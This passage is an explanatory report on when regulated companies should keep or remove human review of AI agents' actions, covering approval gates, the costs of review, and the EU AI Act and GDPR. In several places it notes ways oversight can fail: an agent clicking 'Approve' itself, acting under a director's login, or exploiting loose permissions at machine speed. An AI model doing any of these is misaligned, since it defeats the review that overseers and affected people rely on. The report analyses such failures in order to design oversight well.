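# Human review screens for AI agents in regulated industries: when to keep them and when to remove them

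## What a review screen does and why AI agents make it optional

Companies in regulated industries, such as banks, insurers and drug makers, have long required a person to approve important actions in advance. A manager signs off a large contract. A compliance officer reads an alert about a suspicious payment and either closes it or passes it on. Much of this work happens on a review screen, the interface on which a person sees a proposed action with its evidence and approves, changes or rejects it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps towards a goal someone gave it and carries them out with software tools. It can do this without opening a screen, so a company that uses agents has to decide which screens its people still need. Companies tend to confuse two questions when they decide this, namely whether a law or regulator requires a person to review the action and whether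 that review prevents any harm. The questions need separate answers because a legally required review may catch nothing, and a company may be free to drop a review that is useful.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, describes a procurement agent that negotiates with suppliers. When one supplier offers a multi-year exclusive contract, which the agent may not accept alone, the software stops the deal and calls in the procurement director. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the stop, then approves, rejects or changes the commitment. Routine reorders within agreed limits go through without the director.

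### How agents work without screens

A person updates a customer record by opening a page, finding the field and typing, while a program does it through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program accepts from another. An agent picks a command, sends it, reads the reply and picks the next. Many agents send their commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing the tools available to an agent and calling them. Headless software is business software that programs can use this way, without its screens.

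Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, has turned this idea into a product. It launched Headless 360 on 15 April 2026 with more than 60 new MCP tools, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Headless 360, Salesforce’s new suite of tools*. In its launch announcement, Salesforce claimed that agents could now access everything on its platform through an API, an MCP tool or a typed command. That claim was premature, because the Headless 360 MCP Server, which outside agents use to find and call the platform's functions, was still listed as an open beta four months later (Salesforce, 2026), although a companion server for customer data was generally available.

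The Indian Express noted that customers could already connect agents to Salesforce through standard APIs or custom connectors, though the work could be slow and technical. It also reported that investors feared AI would make companies like Salesforce obsolete, and that Salesforce was likely to charge customers for the work their agents do on its platform. Both are reasons to read the company's statements about safety and control as coming from a seller.

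Salesforce calls the browser "optional" in *Headless Toolkit*, the product page under a newer name, but promises to keep its browser pages. The same page wrongly claims that AI agents cannot navigate user interfaces. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that reads a screen and moves the cursor. An agent that can click can also click "Approve", so a completed approval on a page does not prove that a person pressed the button.

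### The four jobs of a review screen

The procurement director's screen shows evidence and collects the director's decision. It also records who agreed to what, and it may enforce the rule that contracts above the limit need approval before they go out. Although the screen combines these functions, software can enforce the rule and keep the record without it.

The approval gate handles enforcement. It is a software rule that stops an action, whichever route it came by, until someone has recorded an approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia put enforcement in a layer between the agents and their tools. The layer compares each call with a written specification, then allows it, blocks it, edits it (by removing confidential figures, for instance) or holds it for a person. They acknowledge that this works only if every relevant call passes through the layer.

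Commercial software already accepts approvals without a review screen. In Salesforce's *Approve a Record*, the approval is a short message that contains the word "Approve" and the record's number, and the current user must be an assigned approver. A single message can approve a batch, according to Salesforce's *Submit, Approve, or Reject Process Approvals*. Oracle's *Perform Task Action* describes an equivalent command. Without the screen, these systems still enforce the rule about who may approve, but they lose any control that exists only in the screen, such as a warning box.

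The record also remains without the review screen. Salesforce's *Review Approval Work Item Action*, another such command, includes a field for the type of channel. According to *Security Best Practices*, Salesforce also makes users log in through a browser before an outside agent can connect, so that every transaction can be traced to a named user.

A name in a log is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Salesforce's *Best Practices* says that each agent call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, but on the *Headless Toolkit* page Salesforce promises that every agent has its own distinct, auditable identity. The two statements may concern different kinds of agent. In the supply contract example, suppose the agent runs under the director's login and the company has given it access to the approval command. It would then pass the check for an assigned approver,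 and the director's name would appear in the log even if the director had never seen the contract.

In a prototype tested by Luo and Leon-Garcia, enforcement and recording worked with no person present. The software ran a simulated supply chain and stopped for human review 9.3 times per run on average, and a script approved every request. The stops worked, and the log recorded them and showed that a script had answered. In 25 runs, the researchers deliberately showed every agent every tool. The agents proposed 86 actions outside their permissions, and none took effect. Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present this as a security test. The simulation also did not test whether a director would have noticed a bad contract, since no director took part.

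A person still has to see the evidence and make the decision, so they need something to look at, but it doesn't have to be the old page. Salesforce's *Breaking Down the Stack* gives the example of a customer who asks for an addition to a contract. An agent reads the request, fetches the contract, calculates the price, checks the account for warning flags and drafts the amendment. The salesperson then gets the package in Slack, a workplace chat program, to review, approve and send "with a single click".

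An approval button is easy to move from a review screen into a chat window, but the evidence a reviewer needs is harder to fit there. A card in a chat has room for a price and a summary, while a supply contract can run to a hundred pages, and the summary may leave out a harmful clause. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted standard for how a checkpoint should work, including what it should show the reviewer.

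Salesforce has since moved towards more varied screens with AIforce, which lets each user describe an interface in ordinary words and then builds it (Kelly, 2026, *Salesforce wants enterprises to ‘break free of a shared user interface’*). This may suit salespeople, but it creates a problem for approvals, because two approvers with different screens may not have checked the same thing, and an auditor would need to know what each of them saw. Salesforce acknowledges part of this problem in *The Future UI of AI Is All Around You*, where it says the shared screens a team relies on may become harder to find.

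### What "removing the screen" can mean

A company that says it is removing a screen may be doing any of three things, and they carry very different risks.

A company that removes a screen may be removing the data-entry screen, where someone used to type the order into a form. The agent now sends the order directly. Salesforce's Headless 360 is mostly about removing this kind of screen. When the Salesforce co-founder Parker Harris asked "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?", he was talking about where people do their work. A company could stop logging in and still keep every approval it has. Salesforce claims that agents inherit a customer's existing approval chains, business rules and permissions.

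Removing the approval step is a separate choice, and it means the contract goes out without anyone approving it first. A company can do this and leave every page in place by raising the limit below which the agent may act alone.

The most serious change is to remove the ability to intervene, so that nobody can pause the agent, withdraw its access or cancel what it has done. A company can do this unintentionally. If it retires the page staff used to cancel orders without replacing it, they can no longer cancel the orders the agent continues to place.

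Discussions of headless software blur these meanings. *Salesforce Headless 360* (Law, 2026) states that agents handle routine work "without a human in the loop" and that the worker sees only a card, an approval request or a decision prompt. For some of that work, people no longer enter data but still approve the result, while for some they do neither. A compliance officer would need to know which work still has human approval, but the reader can't tell from this description.

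The claim about inherited controls doesn't settle the matter either. Keenan (2026), in *Rohan Kumar Interview*, confirmed that calls through Salesforce's own servers run as a logged-in user with the usual permissions enforced. But he warned that outside programs add their own approval flows and data-retention behaviour, and that an agent can exploit badly set permissions at machine speed. Keenan is a paid adviser to Salesforce, so his warning is stronger evidence than his praise. An agent that searches for any available way to finish a task is more likely to use excess access than a clerk, who may never discover it.

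### Forms of human oversight

Approving an agent's actions before it takes them is one of several ways a person can control it. The examples below all come from the procurement case.

| Form | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | Approves each decision before it takes effect | The director must approve the supply contract before the agent can send it |
| Human on the loop | Monitors a system that acts alone and steps in when needed | A buyer watches the automatic reorders and cancels one that looks wrong |
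| Human in command | Decides whether the company uses the system, for what, and within what limits | The board forbids the agent to negotiate exclusive contracts |
| Kill switch | Stops the system at once | A security officer cuts off the agent's access after it leaks a price limit |
| Appeal after the decision | Reconsiders a finished decision when someone objects | A supplier that the agent rejected asks a buyer to look again |

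Vendors use the label "human in the loop" loosely. Salesforce (2026), in its guidance on securing its MCP servers, writes that the human "remains in the loop" to connect the agent and grant it access to the tools. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to look at the contracts the agent later sends. TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approvals* describes a middle position, in which a person approves a call to a sensitive tool and further calls to the same tool then succeed until a set period ends. If the tool sends contracts and the period is an hour, the director could approve one contract and the agent could send nine more within the hour without further approval.

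Monitoring can catch a mistake too late to undo it. Salesforce imagines a service manager called Kiran who oversees a fleet of agents from a command centre. The display shows what the agents handled overnight and what they escalated, and Kiran's job is to spot what they missed. This may be good enough for customer-service messages, since a manager can usually send a correction. But a supply contract signed overnight already binds the company by the time Kiran sits down. Human-on-the-loop oversight therefore requires actions that someone can reverse, or a delay long enough for someone to step in. A kill switch has the same limit, because stopping an agent doesn't cancel a contract it has already signed.

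An appeal requires someone who knows that a decision hurt them and has a reason to complain, such as a rejected supplier. If the agent instead accepts terms that are bad for its own company, the supplier has no reason to object, and the loss may go unnoticed for years.

### The case for a hybrid design and the case against it

Most proposals let agents do the routine work and keep human review screens for high-stakes decisions, where mistakes can cost more and be harder to reverse. A mistaken reorder leaves some surplus stock in a warehouse, but a mistaken exclusive contract can tie a company to a poor supplier for years, so the director should spend time on the contract. Luo and Leon-Garcia want review wherever human judgement materially affects the safety or usefulness of the outcome, and autonomy for routine work within declared limits. Their design also allows the software to adjust those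 limits, for example by lowering the sum an agent may commit alone after it has spent a quarter accepting unusually thin margins from new suppliers.

Salesforce sells similar tools. Keenan (2026) reported in *TDX 2026 Reporter's Notebook* that they let a company set fixed points where one agent hands work to another, with language models reasoning in between, and let a person approve high-risk agent actions from a phone.

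The objection to approvals is that they slow the work and often check nothing. Salesforce's *Breaking Down the Stack* counts the steps a salesperson takes to answer a request through a browser and calls each one a handoff and a potential delay. An agent that drafts a contract in two minutes and then waits three days for a director saves the company much less time than its speed suggests. Weak checking is the more serious problem. The agent that drafted the contract may also have prepared the summary, so if it misread a clause, the summary is likely to repeat the mistake. A busy director who sees a complete package and one button has little reason to open the contract itself. Luo and Leon-Garcia, who favour checkpoints, accept that frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse, a problem known as approval fatigue. In the worst case, the director delays the contract and then signs it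 unread, and everyone who handles it afterwards assumes that somebody has read it.

A hybrid design also has to sort high-stakes cases from routine ones before anyone has looked at them. A limit on contract value will let through a low-value contract with an unlimited liability clause, or twenty small orders that together commit the company to as much as one large order. Luo and Leon-Garcia raise the same problem with data. It is normal for an agent to read a database, but if it then sends a message to an outsider, it may be leaking data.

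The protection a hybrid design gives therefore depends on the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer and on the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer detects and stops. If a value limit sent 90% of bad contracts to a director, and the director stopped 10% of those, the design would prevent 9% of all bad contracts.

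## When a human review is worth its cost

A director's review that stops only one in ten bad contracts may still be worth its cost if a bad contract is expensive enough. That depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and how much mistakes and reviews cost. A short formula combines these quantities.

### The formula

Suppose an agent proposes an action, such as paying a refund or signing a contract. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong, L the loss if the company acts on a wrong proposal, and h the chance that the reviewer catches it. A review then prevents an average loss of p × h × L.

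The company pays c for each review, which includes the reviewer's time and the cost of the delay. It pays this on every proposal, including the wrong ones that the reviewer misses. Reviewers also block correct proposals by mistake. Let f be the chance that they block a correct proposal and D the resulting loss, such as a supplier who gets tired of waiting and sells to someone else. Correct proposals make up 1 − p of the total, so wrong blocks cost (1 − p) × f × D on average. Review therefore pays when:

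p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derived a rule closely related to this one for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar's rule compares the expected loss from accepting the software's reading with the cost of a review plus the loss from errors that remain after it. It has no separate term for errors that reviewers introduce, though Lonkar accepts that a practical model may need one. The paper is theoretical, so it supports the form of the rule but gives no measured catch rates.

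The two cases below are invented.

| | $100 refund | Large contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance the proposal is wrong (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from a wrong action (L) | $100 | $500,000 |
| Catch rate (h) | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of blocking a correct proposal (f) | 1% | 5% |
| Loss from a wrong block (D) | $5 | $10,000 |
| Cost of review, including delay (c) | $4 | $400 |
| **Average loss prevented per review** | **$1.20** | **$6,000** |
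| **Average cost per review** | **about $4.05** | **$890** |

The refund review costs more than three times what it saves. A company that handles 10,000 such refunds a month would lose about $28,500 by reviewing them all. The contract review gains $5,110 each time, although the agent is no more likely to be wrong and the reviewer is no better at noticing its mistakes.

A company that assumes its reviewers are perfect will overvalue review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the standard cost-loss model, in which a company reviews an answer when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. For the refund, perfect reviewers would justify review once 4% of proposals were wrong. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults and wrongly block a few good proposals, the threshold rises to about 6.7%.

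### When the reviewer catches very little

The contract review costs more than it saves if it catches fewer than about 9% of bad contracts. Each review costs $890, which is 8.9% of the $10,000 that the company would lose on an average contract without review. The director who stops one bad contract in ten saves an average of $1,000 per review, slightly more than the review costs.

If the catch rate is below 9%, a company should consider whether it could have a better review before dropping the one it has. Without a review, it still loses $10,000 per contract on average. If it could raise the catch rate to 60% at the same cost per review, its total would fall to $4,890, made up of $4,000 in missed errors and $890 for the review. The formula doesn't account for this possibility because it only compares a particular review with no review at all.

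To do this, it has to know the catch rate. An ordinary approval log doesn't show that rate, because it counts rejections but not the bad contracts the director approved. Lonkar wants companies to record whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed something that was right or passed on an unclear case. To count accepted errors, someone has to check a sample of approved cases, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

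The catch rate should also exclude errors that a cheaper check would have found anyway. *The End of Code Review* (2026) makes this argument about software, where developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code. As AI reviewers find more defects, fewer remain for people to find, while human review costs as much as before. The paper concludes that human code review is no longer worth its cost. That may be right for some software teams, which can often undo a bad change within minutes. In the contract example, however, automatic checks would have to remove about 85% of the agent's errors, cutting p from 2% to 0.3%, before the director's review stopped being worth its cost.

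### How much evidence justifies removal

Suppose the company believes its agent has already reached that 0.3%. It audits n completed contracts and finds no errors, but the agent may still make some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

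The company therefore needs about 1,000 clean cases to bring the upper bound down to 0.3%. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%, and at that rate the director's review would still save $3,000 and cost about $895. An agent that gets 0.5% of contracts wrong would pass a 300-case audit 22% of the time, even though its contracts would still be worth reviewing. One error in the audit raises the number of cases needed from 1,000 to about 1,600. For the refund, about 45 clean cases would show that the error rate is below 6.7%.

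A company that only wanted to minimize expected cost could use its best estimate of the error rate instead of the upper bound, and would need fewer cases. Using the upper bound puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the review, which seems reasonable when one mistake costs $500,000.

The rule of three also rests on assumptions that a real audit can easily break:

- **The cases are independent.** Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier template may share the same errors, so treating them as separate trials overstates the evidence. A thousand contracts drafted from three templates may tell the company little about a fourth.
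- **The audit is reliable.** If the auditors themselves find only 60% of errors, the company needs about 1,670 clean cases instead of 1,000.
- **The agent stays the same.** A new model, new instructions or a new type of contract can change the error rate, and the old cases then count for much less.

These assumptions make removing the review hardest to justify where the stakes are highest. A company that signs 200 large contracts a year would need five years to collect 1,000 cases, and it would probably replace the agent several times before then. Lonkar calculates that a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean cases. Companies can collect cases faster by testing an agent on old contracts, but only if those contracts resemble the ones it will handle next.

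The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents. The report recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Companies can loosen the approval requirements only after agents demonstrate reliability. Developers should base this on performance data, while the companies that deploy the agents choose the forms of oversight. The recommendation doesn't specify how many clean cases count as demonstrated reliability. A company can get that number from the formula and the rule of three, and should set it before the audit begins so that it isn't tempted to stop at the first convenient clean run.

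### What the simple formula leaves out

L is the loss that remains after the company has done what it can to reverse the mistake. If the company could notice and cancel 80% of bad contracts without charge, L would fall to $100,000 and the review would save $1,200, only a little more than the review costs. A cancellation clause or a delay before the contract takes effect can therefore partly replace the review.

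An estimate of the average loss can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one wrong contract in 1,000 costs $200 million. This adds $200,000 to the average loss, but a company that has seen only 50 wrong contracts has a 95% chance of having seen none of these, and its estimate of L would then be far too low. If a $200 million loss would bankrupt the company, the average is the wrong measure, because the company can't make up the loss on later contracts. A fixed limit on how much an agent may commit protects the company better here than a more careful estimate.

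The formula treats each action separately, but an agent may build one action on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through unreviewed actions, so the expected harm per action rises as the agent does more without review. The cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the initial expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and 8% when it is 80% of that cost. If errors did not spread, the cheapest policy in both cases would be to review nothing. The paper presents the model as conceptual and does not estimate it from data. The model also counts no harm from reviewed actions, so it overstates the benefit of review.

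#### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

The catch rate falls when the director relies on a summary that repeats the agent's mistakes. Suppose the director catches 60% of the errors visible in the summary and none of the others. If the summary hides half of all errors, the overall catch rate is 30% and the review is still worth its cost. It is no longer worth its cost when the summary hides more than about 85% of errors.

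Using a second AI agent as the reviewer doesn't necessarily help. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models review arrangements in which all the agents on a task, including the proposer, sometimes make the same error. When they do, a second agent's agreement adds no information. The model assumes that human errors are independent of the agents' errors, but a company loses this advantage if its reviewers see only what the agent chose to show them. A director who reads the contract before the agent's summary is more likely to stay independent.

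#### Queues and the effort people put in

Waits for review can grow as a team takes on more work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs the errors it missed. In their model, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. Missed errors also lengthen waits by making the work unpredictable, because most drafts take a few minutes but a few come back as long repairs.

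In the contract example, the review would no longer be worth its cost once c exceeded about $5,500. If the director's time costs $300 and each day of delay costs $500, c passes that amount after a wait of between ten and eleven days.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that the catch rate can fall when the queue grows. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost will let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. This is a sensible response to the workload, but it means a company can't assume that a catch rate measured in a quiet month will hold in a busy one.

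The catch rate may also depend on how reliable the reviewer believes the agent to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed AI drafts containing financial figures. The instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking every line saved time on average once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. Across 540 sessions, the reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two near that rate, although partial checks would have been useful. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but if they behave similarly, they will check a more reliable agent less carefully, and the error rate p and the catch rate h will fall together.

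### Letting the agent choose what to send

A company can have its agent send only the doubtful contracts to a human reviewer. One method is selective prediction, in which a system handles the cases it is most confident about and sets the others aside. Another is learning to defer, in which developers train the system to decide which cases should go to a human expert.

A company with time for only 20 reviews a week needs a good ranking, so that the director sees the 20 most doubtful contracts. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that selective prediction needs only a correct ranking. Deciding whether a particular contract needs review is harder, because the agent's confidence must then match its real success rate. In the contract example, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.7% sure, so it must be able to tell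 99.7% from 98%.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight language models decide whether to act or pass a case to a person. The models first predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on that prediction. They overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Their willingness to act also varied widely. Some passed half of their cases to a person when their accuracy was about 54%, while others still did so at over 90%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how willing it was to act, so a company would have to test each model.

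The researchers improved these decisions by telling GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking a person, and by giving it more room to reason. Its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model made almost no mistakes after further training, but its prompts stated how accurate each prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, which few companies could supply for an individual contract, its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

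Past results may provide a substitute. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models look up 50 similar tasks on which they had stated similar confidence and see how often they had been right. Setting aside the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the remaining agent tasks by up to 8.7 percentage points. In one of their examples, an agent ordering groceries is 90% confident because every command has returned a success message, but the delivery date is wrong. A record of similar failures could lower its confidence the next time. However, the method needs checked outcomes, and a company that stops reviewing and auditing will stop producing them.

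Sending a doubtful case to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer handles such cases better than the agent. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves this for accuracy, which improves only when the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the model hands over. A contract clause that confuses the agent may also confuse a company director, so the company might do better to send it to a specialist lawyer.

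None of these methods sends the agent's confident mistakes to a reviewer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of payments in the main US food-benefit programme to show how much this can matter. When reviewers corrected every real error that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When the simulation added ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 reached it even if reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors. Compliance teams similarly examine a sample of the cases that did not trigger an alert, a practice called below-the-line testing.

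### Reasons for a human that do not depend on catching errors

A company may have good reasons to keep a human reviewer even if that person never catches a mistake. A court, the other party or the company's own rules may recognise only a particular person's approval as binding. The board may also want a named manager who has to explain a contract if it goes wrong. And anyone harmed by a decision, such as a supplier the agent rejected, can reasonably ask for a hearing from a person who can consider facts missing from the file. The hearing can matter to the supplier even if the decision stays the same.

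These reasons can outweigh the formula, but not all of them require approval in advance. Legal authority may require it, while a hearing can take place after the decision and a manager can be accountable for limits set months earlier. A company should record which reason applies. If it keeps a reviewer only for the signature, it shouldn't also list that reviewer as a safeguard against error.

Holding someone accountable also creates a serious problem when they have little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, and this protects the system and the people behind it.

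Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish objects that people blamed the operators and overlooked those who had designed the control room and run the plant, but doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes.

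A director who approves 60 contracts a day from one-paragraph summaries is in a similar position. When a bad contract is discovered, the log shows the director's name but not the name of the person who set the daily number and the summary length.

One reply to Elish is to give reviewers real control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough power to act on it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer without time or evidence would fail their test whatever the log recorded. This reply works where a company can afford proper reviews, but it doesn't help when an agent takes thousands of small actions that nobody could examine one by one.

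In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) address that situation by asking the person in charge to set rules, limits and escalation conditions before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise the rules. They hold that person responsible for what the agent does, even without fault, because the person had the chance to take precautions. In the case of the contracts, responsibility would move from the director who clicked to the executive who set the limits. This is fairer than blaming the director, but an executive may also have a poor idea of what the agent will do under those limits. Baum and colleagues discuss bad luck and the illusion of control as objections.

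*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and proposes strict liability, under which a company would be liable for harm whether or not it had been careless. The proposal would place responsibility on the people who configure the agent. It would rely on records that the software captures at the time, because an agent's later explanation of its behaviour is unreliable. A company could then not avoid liability to an outsider by blaming the agent or a junior reviewer. But when a bad contract hurts only the company that signed it, no outsider has a claim, and the company could still dismiss the director. The records would at least let the director show how little time and evidence the company had provided.

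## Laws that require a person in decisions about individuals

When an agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant bears most of the loss. The lender only misses some interest, so a lender that put only its own losses into the cost formula might drop a review that applicants badly need. Several laws limit the freedom to drop reviews of decisions about a person's credit, job or medical care.

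The laws differ in when a person has to act. American health insurance rules require a clinician to decide before a refusal goes out. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to step in while the system runs. Data protection law mostly lets people request a human review after an automated decision. None of these laws covers an ordinary supply contract between two companies, so any legal duty to have a director approve one must come from elsewhere.

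### The EU AI Act requires someone who can intervene

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. These purposes include recruitment, creditworthiness assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

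The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A provider could therefore hardly sell a credit-scoring agent that gave its overseers no interface. But the interface doesn't have to be the page where loan officers used to work.

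The provider must also enable the overseers to do five things, as far as each is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. For a credit agent, the screen might show that refusals had doubled overnight.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A standing warning might meet this duty on paper while the loan officer continues to accept everything.
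- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 tells the officer nothing without the scale and the data behind it.
- (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The officer must be able to grant a loan that the agent would refuse.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt, through a stop button or something similar.

None of these duties requires a person to approve every output. The last two require the overseer to have the power to intervene, though the overseer may rarely use it.

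Article 14(5) of the same law sets an approval requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The software could enforce this dual authorisation with an approval gate. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

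The Act's introductory recitals support the same reading. A passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for mechanisms that help an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 by having an officer serve as a human on the loop, monitoring a credit agent that acts on its own.

This freedom is limited because oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy and must aim to prevent or minimise harm. An officer who watches 5,000 decisions a day can't prevent much harm if each decision takes effect immediately. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because companies intend them to work largely without people. For instance, an officer may override a refusal only after the agent has sent it.

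It is also unclear how a regulator would check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether the oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that the override button exists, but only an experiment would show what share of errors the officer catches. Technical standards might eventually settle the method. As of October 2026, however, the only harmonised standard to have appeared for high-risk systems concerned providers' quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

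#### The deployer's staff

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A clerk who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent probably lacks the authority. Support could reasonably include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no minimum and leaves the organisation free to organise its own resources.

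Deployers must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as the Act defines such a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. When an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about people, the deployer must tell them, even if an officer makes the final decision.

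### Preparatory tasks and the limits of a human signature

A company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human approver, though the approver helps it comply with the high-risk rules. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification explain that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

An exemption is available under Article 6(3) for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four kinds of task that can qualify:

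- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

For review screens, the most important boundary is what counts as preparatory work. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *EU AI Act News* (2026), reports that under the draft guidelines, pointing an operator to relevant data could be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and is not. Copying income figures from payslips into a table might therefore count as preparatory, but it would not if the agent also added "recommend refusal".

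An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever task it performs. This rule affects credit agents because profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's economic situation or reliability, which credit scoring involves.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats connected systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields, also a law firm, describes a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. To use this exception, a company whose payslip reader feeds its table straight into the scoring agent would have to show that the reader doesn't contribute to the scoring.

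Providers make this assessment themselves, but they must document it and register the exempted system. They must do this without final guidance, because the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 but the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that a final version will follow. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expected it by the end of the year, and The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft on 12 November.

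### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 3 December 2026). The Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the technical standards.

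Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities follow a separate rule. A lender that installs a credit agent in November 2027 could in principle stay outside Article 14 by leaving the agent unchanged. In practice, the exemption may not last long, because companies often update their agents, and a new model or set of tools could count as a significant change.

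### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

A lender in the EU already has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 covers solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples.

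The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore involve an officer before the refusal and stay outside Article 22, or use one of the exceptions and make a person available afterwards to applicants who ask.

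On the first route, the officer's involvement has to be real. Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A screen that showed only a score and a button would fail this test, since the officer couldn't consider data that the screen left out.

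The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

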